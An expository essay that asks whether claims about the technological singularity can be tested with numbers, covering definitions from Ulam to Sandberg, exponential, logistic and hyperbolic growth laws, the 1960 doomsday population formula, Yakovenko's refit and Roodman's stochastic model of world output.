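# Can the technological singularity be tested with numbers?

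## What a measurable claim about the singularity looks like

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly in words. Since 1960 a smaller group of researchers has tried to quantify it by fitting curves to world population (a 1960 formula predicted that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026), world output, lists of historical milestones, energy use, economic statistics and, most recently, the performance of AI systems. Several of these curves predict a date. Whether a curve or date tests anything depends on what its author meant by a singularity, and definitions differ considerably.

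### Senses of the word

Later writers treat a single sentence in an obituary as the origin of the idea. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, a mathematician and computing pioneer, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Writers often attribute these words to von Neumann, but Ulam did not put them in quotation marks, and the phrase may be Ulam's own. Both men knew that, in mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to any value, rather than simply growing to infinity. Ulam probably meant the phrase figuratively, and he named no quantity or date.

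In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

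Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was most concerned with how such machines would limit forecasting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point at which "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours would be driving events. He noted that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress, and insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity.

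The inventor Ray Kurzweil returned to acceleration. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he derived it from the exponential growth of technology in general. (Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist who plots the flow of energy through societies and machines, applies the word more loosely still, to any major evolutionary milestone.)

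Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that evidence for one of these ideas need not be evidence for the others. He thought that accelerating change, the limit of prediction and the intelligence explosion support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's smooth curve of computer performance to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people, is making a forecast that Vinge's thesis rules out. The forecast also assumes that those machines would not speed up the curve, which Good's thesis denies. So a perfectly steady exponential that continued for decades after such machines existed would be evidence for the strong version of Kurzweil's view and against Good's.

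### Which senses imply a curve

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sorted the literature more finely. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
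- a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until something gives
- the inflexion point of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress in finite time

According to Sandberg, four of these involve the growth of some technological or cognitive capability: accelerating change, self-improvement, the intelligence explosion and the complexity disaster. The inflexion point does too, to some extent. Infinite progress is a curve by definition, but he thought few authors, if any, believe in it.

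The other meanings of "singularity" can come true without any acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with what he calls a linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. For a long time people notice little, because they are poor at telling one sub-human level from another. Then machine intelligence passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising. A superintelligence has emerged, perhaps to general surprise, without any change in the growth rate. Someone who means only this by the singularity is making no claim about growth, so evidence that growth is accelerating or steady can neither confirm nor refute it.

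Good's explosion does imply a curve, but it begins in the future. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, wrote such a model in 1985, and Sandberg works through it. Machines of near-human ability join the community of computer scientists. The larger that community is, the faster computing power per dollar doubles, and the same money then buys more machines. The size of the community reaches infinity in under five years if spending is high, in about eleven years if it is a tenth as high, and in a little over twenty-one years if it is a hundredth as high. These times are counted from the day the machines reach near-human ability. Before that day the feedback has not begun, so the record of the last thousand years, which human brains produced unaided, carries little information about what happens once it does. Sandberg concluded that historical data can probably neither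 support nor dispute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

The remaining option is to measure the loop itself. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, divides the loop into improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Delays are shortest in software and longest in building factories. Each kind of improvement could in principle have its own rate. Yudkowsky recast Good's claim in similar terms, asking how much growth cognitive work yields when a system reinvests it in its own improvement. He called this an open problem.

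### Three growth laws

Where a singularity claim does imply a curve, the choice is usually among three. Exponential growth has the formula

x = a·exp(gt)

where x is the quantity, t is time, a is the value at time zero and g is the growth rate. The increase per year is proportional to the amount already there (dx/dt = g·x), so the percentage rate never changes. The doubling time, which is the time x takes to double, is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. At 2% a year it is 35 years, whether x is small or enormous. An exponential gets as large as one likes if one waits, and at every date it is finite.

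Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts in the same way and meets a ceiling K:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), with the solution x = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential at rate r. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero. The curve is steepest at time m, when x is half of K, and after that the quantity never doubles again. Sandberg gives one reason to expect such a slowdown eventually. Even if a civilisation spreads through space at the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows only as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. He is less sure that knowledge has a ceiling.

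Hyperbolic growth comes from a small change to the exponential rule. Let the yearly increase be proportional to a power of x slightly, or much, greater than one:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+1/k)

Here k is positive and a is a rate constant, no longer the starting value. To solve the equation, move every x to the left, which gives x^(−1−1/k) dx = a dt, and integrate both sides. The left side becomes −k·x^(−1/k) and the right side becomes a·t plus a constant. Writing that constant as −a·T and rearranging,

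x^(−1/k) = (a/k)·(T − t)

and therefore

x = C/(T − t)^k, with C = (k/a)^k

As t approaches T, the denominator goes to zero and x goes to infinity. T, the pole, is a calendar date.

The percentage growth rate under this law is k/(T − t), so it rises without limit as t approaches the pole at T. The doubling time is (T − t)·(1 − 2^(−1/k)). With k = 1, that is exactly half the time remaining, so a quantity 100 years from the pole doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12½. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years because these ever-shorter intervals add up to 100.

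Sandberg writes the whole family as X′ = gX^φ, where φ equals 1 + 1/k. If φ is below 1, the quantity keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if φ is above 1, the equation has a pole. Even small increasing returns can therefore produce radical growth, which Sandberg calls the most solid finding of his survey. The time left until the pole equals k divided by the current growth rate. A quantity now growing at 2% a year would reach the pole in 50 years if φ = 2, in 500 years if φ = 1.1, and in 5,000 years if φ = 1.01. Predicting whether the pole falls within anyone's lifetime therefore requires a precise estimate of φ.

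Estimating φ for one factor alone is also not enough. Sandberg describes a growth model in which research draws on both capital and past inventions. Neither feedback is strong enough to cause explosive growth by itself, but together they can produce a pole even with a fixed population.

Some economists rule out φ above 1 in advance. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg quotes, hold that in a plausible model, knowledge must not reach infinity in finite time or start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Of the three cases, only exact exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simple equation need not hold for all time. A hyperbola might describe several centuries accurately and then stop applying. The objection seems right, but anyone who proposes such an equation should then give some account of when it stops applying.

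### What the laws look like on paper

In the invented numbers below, all three quantities equal 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 50.

| Year | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Logistic (ceiling of 4) | Hyperbolic (k = 1, pole in year 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 2.83 | 2.54 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 10.00 |
| 99 | 3.94 | 2.98 | 100.00 |

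Up to year 50 the columns differ by at most about ten per cent, so modest errors in old data would hide the difference. By year 90 the difference is obvious. Most of the evidence that separates the laws lies close to the pole or the ceiling, but a forecaster would like to tell them apart before then.

On a plot with linear scales on both axes, exponential and hyperbolic curves both look flat and then shoot up, and the first half of an S-curve can look much the same. Kurzweil's chapter has such a drawing, with a "knee of the curve" marked where the exponential trend starts to become noticeable. But an exponential has no knee, because any two stretches of equal length have the same shape apart from their vertical scale. The apparent bend depends on the height of the vertical axis. Kurzweil's axis stops at 160, and the knee would appear earlier if it stopped at 16 and later if it stopped at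 1,600.

A semi-log plot has an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Logistic growth starts straight and then levels off, while hyperbolic growth curves upwards ever more steeply. An upward bend is evidence against a constant growth rate, but it does not establish a pole, a finite date at which the quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg reports two equations from the roboticist Hans Moravec that illustrate this. If X′ = (1 + log X)·X, then X = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential, which curves upwards for ever but is finite at every date. If X′ = (1 + (log X)²)·X, then X = exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. The two would be hard to tell apart in noisy data covering a few doublings.

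On a log-log plot both axes are logarithmic, and a power law such as C/(T − t)^k becomes a straight line of slope −k. Calendar dates have no natural zero, so the horizontal axis has to show the distance to a chosen reference date, and that choice affects the shape of the line. Measured back from year 100, the points in the table's hyperbolic column lie exactly on a line of slope −1. Measured back from year 110, the same points form a curve whose slope steepens from about −1.1 at the start to nearly −4 at the end. If an observer in year 90 counts "years before the present", the line instead flattens towards the present, and real hyperbolic growth appears to be slowing. An exponential can also look like a power law. When the first column is plotted against the distance to a date a thousand years away, the slope changes only from about −13.9 to −12.5 over the century, and most people would see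 the line as straight. If a researcher tries many reference dates and keeps the one that gives the straightest line, the straightness is partly a result of that selection.

Plotting the percentage growth rate against the size of the quantity, both on logarithmic scales, avoids this problem because it leaves out dates. Exponential growth gives a horizontal line, hyperbolic growth a rising line of slope 1/k, and logistic growth a line that drops near the ceiling. The economist Michael Kremer made a similar comparison for world population and found, according to Sandberg's summary, that the growth rate had historically been proportional to population, which is the case k = 1. However, growth rates come from differences between neighbouring data points, so errors that are small relative to the totals can be large relative to the differences.

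### From a claim to a test

To test a claim about the singularity, we need a quantity that people who disagree about the singularity would measure in the same way. An equation that predicts a date is not enough. One of Sandberg's examples is the "mindstep" formula of Gerald Hawkins, who fitted a series to five fundamental shifts in human thought. Each gap in the series is a quarter of the one before, so the dates converge, in this case on 2053. The formula gives steps in about 6100 BCE and in 11, 1543 and 1926 CE, with the next in late 2021. An enthusiast could say that this step was ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, and a sceptic could disagree. Neither would be mistaken, because the formula doesn't define what counts as a mindstep.

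A measurable claim also needs to be compared with a rival model, because almost any curve with two or three free constants will fit a rising series tolerably well. The economist Robin Hanson provided a serious alternative for world output. According to Sandberg, Hanson matched estimates spanning two million years with three exponential modes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A hyperbola fit less well. Sandberg also warns that people who already expect a singularity of a given type are more likely to try models that contain one.

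The two hypotheses must also disagree about something observable. Under both a hyperbola and Hanson's modes, growth is far faster today than in antiquity, so that fact favours neither. Within an era, the growth rate should climb continuously as the quantity grows under the hyperbola, but stay roughly constant for many doublings and then jump under Hanson's account. Testing them therefore requires growth rates over recent generations, and a chart of the last ten thousand years is of little use.

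Finally, some possible result has to count against the claim, and preferably the claimant names it in advance. Vinge did this fairly well. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what people would see if the singularity were not going to happen: hardware performance would begin to level off early in the new century because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. The test is still lopsided, because levelling would have hurt his thesis, but someone who expected only faster computers would also have predicted continued improvement. Good was bolder about timing and thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. None was, which counts against his timing but has little effect on his argument about machines designing machines.

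### What a pole can mean

Kurzweil's singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, which stays finite at every finite time. He uses the function y = 1/x to explain the mathematical sense of the word, but says of technology that "the growth rates remain finite, although extraordinarily large". Critics have sometimes dismissed the technological singularity as unphysical because no population, output or computing speed can be infinite, but that objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil's version. An exponential also has no particular moment at which it becomes vertical, so a date for his kind of singularity has to come from an added threshold, such as machines matching human intelligence.

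Researchers who do fit a pole usually read it as a sign that the equation will stop working. Sandberg compares it with the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity, which mark the limits within which the theory applies. Near the pole, he suggests, factors that the modeller left out become important, or growth passes into a different regime. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) found population and economic growth rates consistent with a common pole at 2052, give or take ten years. They likewise interpreted it as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour. The model for this is a phase transition such as boiling or magnetisation. Some quantities would become infinite in an infinitely large sample, but in any real sample they rise to a rounded peak. Johansen and Sornette expected such finite-size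 effects to smooth the approach, and thought it quite possible that humanity had already entered the transition.

This reading is reasonable physics, but it can make a claim very hard to refute. Continued acceleration fits the hyperbola, and a slowdown decades before the pole can be explained as an early start to the transition. Sandberg holds that a model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on how it breaks down at the singular date. That is a fair rule for judging the equation, but it doesn't support the date, which is the part that attracts attention.

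We can make the date partly testable by working out how close to the pole the law could hold. With k = 1, the doubling time is half the time remaining. If a quantity depends on something that cannot double in less than ten years, say because factories take that long to build in sufficient numbers, then the hyperbola must fail at least twenty years before its pole. A researcher who publishes a pole at 2052 and accepts that limit therefore predicts that growth will leave the curve by 2032 and keep accelerating until about then. A slowdown that began half a century earlier would count against the law, whatever the transition was called.

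## The 1960 formula that put infinite population on 13 November 2026

The oldest of these curves tracks population rather than the power of machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reaches infinity late in 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. The three chose a quantity that everyone measures in the same way and published a margin of error with their date, so anyone could later check the prediction.

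### Why more people might mean faster growth

They began with simple bookkeeping. If γ is the number of births per person per year and θ the number of deaths, a population N changes at the rate

dN/dt = (γ − θ)·N = a·N

They called *a*, the percentage growth rate, the "productivity" of the individual. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as the population grows, since crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If *a* falls linearly with population size, the population follows the S-curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

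Von Foerster and his students suspected that people differ from fruit flies because they can talk to each other. They put the point in terms of game theory. Creatures that cannot communicate each play against all the others for a nearly fixed prize. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, until in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so it copes better with hazards and improves its members' living conditions. The authors therefore let productivity rise with numbers:

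a = a₀·N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation gives the hyperbolic law, whose solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k. Here K is a constant and t₀ is the pole, which they named "doomsday".

Cooperation may well improve living conditions, but the equation also requires better conditions to keep widening the gap between births and deaths. This assumption is the weak step in the argument. The paper remarks only that productivity reflects the standard of living "in a sense", and it tests the resulting curve without testing the assumption itself.

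### The fit

They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and tried to exclude any that merely repeated another. (They left the 1958 figure out of the calculation.) A least-squares fit gave

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the population. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November, a Friday in 2026, was von Foerster's birthday. The choice of day was a joke, since the margin of error runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

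To show that the date was stable, the paper claimed that earlier rulers could have used the same equation with the population evidence available in their time. Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper did not include the calculations. The exercise also assumes the hyperbolic law, which is what is in doubt, so it shows at most that someone who already believed the law would have kept arriving at similar dates.

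Running the formula backwards gave 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors conceded that their assumption about communication lost its meaning that far back. They were much less cautious in the other direction. The population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, and they inferred a principle of "adequate technology": people had always managed to feed themselves. It had held for over a hundred generations, and they concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would hold for at least three more. Their great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve. "They will be squeezed to death." (By the formula and the paper's own figure for the Earth's land area, the crowd reaches one person per square metre about eleven hours before the pole.)

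### Ahead of the curve, then far behind it

Demographers disliked the paper. Letters to *Science*, which had published it, called the prediction "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a reprint of an article by the historian Alan MacEachern. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes the demographer Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that events would discredit the prediction in record time. Dorn was wrong about that. The table compares the formula's results for the start of each year with rounded UN estimates.

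| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Gap | Growth rate required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above the curve | 1.9% a year |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% above | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below | 14% |

For about thirty years, the world had more people than the doomsday formula predicted. The mathematician James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in 1975, and Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" there in 1987. Umpleby lists both among the follow-ups in *Papers on World Population*, on his website. His 1987 title was accurate. According to MacEachern, population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993, halfway to doomsday, and until then the formula had done better than most experts.

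Signs that the formula would fail appeared much earlier in the growth rate than in the population totals. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to an ABC News report relayed in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula required only 1.6% that year, so population was growing faster than predicted. The actual rate then fell while the required rate kept rising. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the four-billionth person to 1974 and the five-billionth to 1987. Growth between those dates averaged 1.7% a year, compared with 2.1% for the formula. In Umpleby's figures, population was still ahead of the formula in 1987, but it had lost about half its lead in twelve years.

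Doubling times give the same result without any fitting. The population went from one billion in about 1800 to two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022, so the doublings took roughly 127, 47 and 48 years. Under the hyperbola, the last doubling should have taken about 27 years and finished by 2001.

Population growth turned down in the 1960s, which seems too early to be the rounding-off that physicists expect close to a pole. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of all people, so if every one of them had a baby every year, the population would grow by at most 25% a year, minus deaths. The formula's growth rate passes 25% in late 2022. The Week reports that *Science*, looking back in October 2026, used an even looser limit, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The formula reaches that limit in the spring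 of 2025. Biology alone would therefore have let the population follow the formula into the 2020s.

### What the curve left out

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Nobody in 1960 knew that the all-time peak in growth was only a few years away. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, was more critical, saying that population had grown because more children survived and that specialists at the time knew this could not accelerate for ever. Sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease had cut deaths in early life, while families were not having many more children.

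Spears's objection can be stated using the 1960 paper's own equation, in which growth is the birth rate, γ, minus the death rate, θ, and θ cannot fall below zero. The birth rate around 1960 was roughly 35 per thousand people a year. If it had stayed there and nobody had died, growth would have been 3.5% a year, enough to satisfy the formula only until about 1998. After that, the birth rate would have had to rise faster and faster. Instead, it has fallen by more than half since 1960. Parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive, and contraception, women's education and paid work, and the move to cities also lowered the birth rate.

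A 7% error over two millennia is decent evidence that the growth rate had risen with population, but little evidence of why. If growth sped up because larger coalitions are more productive, it should have kept speeding up, whereas if fewer children were dying, the acceleration had to stop once most of them survived. Both explanations produce much the same curve before 1960, so a closer fit could not have distinguished them. Separate series for births and deaths might have, and demographers had those, at least for many countries.

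Demographers understood how births and deaths change a population, but that did not make them good forecasters. According to IBTimes UK, the Australian demographer Peter McDonald told ABC that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. The 1960 formula, which has three constants and ignores births and deaths, gave more accurate forecasts than most experts for thirty years, but by 2020 its error was 70%.

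### Did the authors mean it?

Demographers distinguish a projection, which calculates what would happen if certain rates continued, from a forecast, which is what the author expects to happen. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection that population will approach infinity on the given date "if it grows as it has grown" for the past two millennia. The three authors returned to the distinction in 1962, in a reply in *Science* titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

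There is good evidence that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe in infinite numbers of people and was using the equation to get attention. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady, at whatever level, by matching births to deaths. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, draws on von Foerster's archive and places the article within cybernetics, on the reasoning that a species that can organise itself well enough to escape famine can also organise itself to have fewer children. He adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and "never broke character". Von Foerster alone wrote the replies to the letters in *Science*, and he once drafted a withering rebuttal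 to one letter before learning that it was a joke.

Readers mostly overlooked that the prediction was conditional. Fifteen days after the paper appeared in 1960, Science News left the condition out of its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*. Textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation at face value into the 1980s, and in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry used it before a Canadian parliamentary committee to argue for pesticides. When the date came, the economist Javier Birchenall told ABC that the paper had been a provocative warning about exceptional growth, not a literal prophecy.

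That seems a fair account of the motives of von Foerster and his colleagues, but it doesn't settle what they claimed. If the paper had only made a projection, the population in 2026 could not prove it wrong, because a projection is only arithmetic. But the paper also said that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it expressed confidence that the technological condition behind the growth would last another three generations. It also proposed a law that human populations grow faster as they get larger. That law could be tested, and it failed within a few years of publication. MacEachern wonders whether von Foerster was betting that women, if free to choose, would steer humanity away from disaster. If so, the equation failed for the reason he had hoped.

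### A shorter hyperbola, and a new date

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/N against the calendar date. A hyperbola with k = 1 becomes a straight line on this plot and reaches zero at the pole, so one can draw the graph without first choosing a pole.

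The data did not follow one line. Until about 3000 BCE growth was roughly exponential and very slow, with the population taking some 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. It then gradually quickened. Yakovenko describes the whole stretch up to 1700 with a logistic equation whose sign he has reversed, so that crowding speeds growth up:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Here T and C are constants. Growth is exponential when N is small, because the first term dominates, and hyperbolic when N is large, because the second does. The equation has its pole in 3130 when fitted to the data before 1700. The line on his plot becomes about four times steeper around 1700, and the line from then until 2000 gives a pole in 2030.

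So the 1960 law held for about three centuries, not the twenty claimed for it. Yakovenko's result also undermines the story about Elizabeth I. On his figures, a forecaster with data only up to 1700 would have put doomsday eleven hundred years too late. His population estimates differ from those available in 1960, and the early ones are very uncertain, but a date that moves by a millennium when the data change gives little support to the claim that earlier forecasters could have found it. Even recent data fix the date only loosely, because a later pole can be offset by a larger exponent. Yakovenko notes that Johansen and Sornette, using figures up to 2000, had tried poles at 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

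He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In support, he finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. Carbon dioxide above its pre-industrial level therefore grew hyperbolically too. He suggests that the two drove each other, since fuel supported more people and more people extracted more fuel. This is plausible for the later part of the period. However, two series that both climb steeply for three centuries will correlate well even if neither drives the other, and 1700 is early for coal to have altered world population. Cohen emphasises the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

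After 2000 the population points bend away from the line. To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaces the distance to the pole, 2030 − t, with √((2030 − t)² + 32²), which never reaches zero. The formula then gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of infinity, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Yakovenko also predicts that annual CO₂ emissions will peak in 2030. The two peaks fall in the same year because he set the turning point of the CO₂ curve to 2030 to match the population curve and chose a function that levels off.

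The predicted decline in population likewise comes from the replacement formula, which is symmetrical about 2030 and so makes the future a mirror image of the past. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier modified the same hyperbola so that population levels off instead of falling. Yakovenko rejects that version because it puts the fastest yearly increase at the pole, whereas the increase peaked decades before 2030. Yakovenko's own curve has a similar fault, since its percentage growth rate peaks at about 1.6% in 1998, while the real rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963. He suggests that growth had to slow because a population cannot multiply by 2.7 in much less than a human lifetime. His fit gives a minimum of 64 years for that increase, compared with 43 years at the 1963 rate.

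Yakovenko's forecast can be checked soon. Popular Science put the world's population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, already above the maximum he predicts for 2030. The World Bank series he used runs slightly below the UN's, which may explain part of the excess. But his curve has the population growing only about 0.4% a year in 2026, while the UN estimates for 2020 to 2024 imply nearly 1%. Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings.

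## A growth model of world output since 10,000 BCE and the doubts about its data

Population growth slowed after the 1960s, but invention did not obviously slow with it. If new ideas make growth speed up, the effect depends on how many inventors a society can support, and a rich world with small families may support more of them than a poor world with large ones. Output could then, in principle, keep accelerating after population had stopped accelerating. A few researchers therefore switched from counting people to estimating gross world product, the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for prices.

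### From more people to more output

Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population contains more potential inventors, and each invention can raise everyone's output because any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a physical tool such as a plough. Kremer also adopted Malthus's assumption that, until recently, extra food led to extra people and left income per head roughly unchanged. Under these assumptions, a larger population improves technology faster, and better technology supports a larger population, which produces the same hyperbolic law that von Foerster's group had derived from coalitions. Kremer fitted growth rates instead of totals, using population figures that went back a million years. He estimated that the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.03 in one version and 1.22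 in another, where 1 means exact proportionality.

The loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children, and Kremer modified his model to allow for this. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead replaced population with output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), because he thought output was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. One reader commented that models of early growth normally stop working at some point, so the failure of the population model was not puzzling. That is a fair warning, but Roodman also had a theoretical reason to expect output to accelerate.

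He explains it with a small example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Every input has tripled, so output grows ninefold, to 36. By the same arithmetic, output grows 49-fold in the next generation.

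Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this outcome and produces steady growth only because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman found that if every input can respond to output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. Hyperbolic growth is therefore compatible with standard economics, but estimating the strength of the feedback requires data.

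### Putting chance into the equation

Roodman's equation is, informally,

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s measures how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ is a constant rate of loss, as when skills fade or knowledge dies out. B measures how strongly growth rises with size. It equals 1/k in the earlier notation, so any B above zero can produce a pole.

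Roodman included random shocks for two reasons. First, Kremer's method attached a separate error to each interval between observations, but a plague or a war also changes the base for all later growth. A version of Kremer's model that is correct for five-year steps is therefore slightly wrong for ten-year steps, which matters because the first two estimates of world output are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Second, Roodman hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

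Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the full version:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets its size. Roodman chose the square root so that he could solve the equation. If X = Y^(−B), then X follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller analysed in 1951 and that financial economists later used for interest rates. As output goes to infinity, X goes to zero, so the explosion happens when X first reaches zero. Feller's results give the probability of that for any future date. A drawback is that B also affects the size of the shocks, and Roodman acknowledges that this may misstate how random history has been.

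To fit the model, he calculated the probability of each observation given the one before it, and searched for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most probable. Ancient observations counted a third as much as modern ones. He also tested the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. His estimates varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. The method therefore estimates B well if history followed the equation.

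### Infinite output in 2047

In Roodman's preferred fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated futures that start from actual output in 2019 reach infinity by 2047, and the 95% margin on that median is 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This figure is weak evidence that output will reach infinity, because both it and the 16-year margin depend on the equation being right and staying right.

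The dates vary far more when the simulations start in 10,000 BCE. One of twenty simulated histories reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE, and the median date is 1527 CE. When Roodman started a million years ago instead, which added three even more speculative estimates, humanity had only a 2% chance of ever taking off under the fitted model. He suggests we may be the lucky case, since only a species that took off could ask the question, but he also thinks the model is surely incomplete.

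He repeated the fit with different data:

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient output up to 2.7 times lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient output up to 2.7 times higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
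| Preferred series, stopped at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, stopped at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The predicted date of the explosion hardly depends on the ancient figures, but it depends heavily on the recent ones. With data up to 2000, the median prediction was 31 years away, and with data up to 2019 it was still 28 years away.

A hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a pole in 2047 implies that output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman posted the paper to a public archive in May 2026, but its text and data are still those of June 2020. The simple hyperbola implies that output rose by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026. Growth at 3.7% a year would have raised it by only 29%, and the pandemic kept the actual rise below that.

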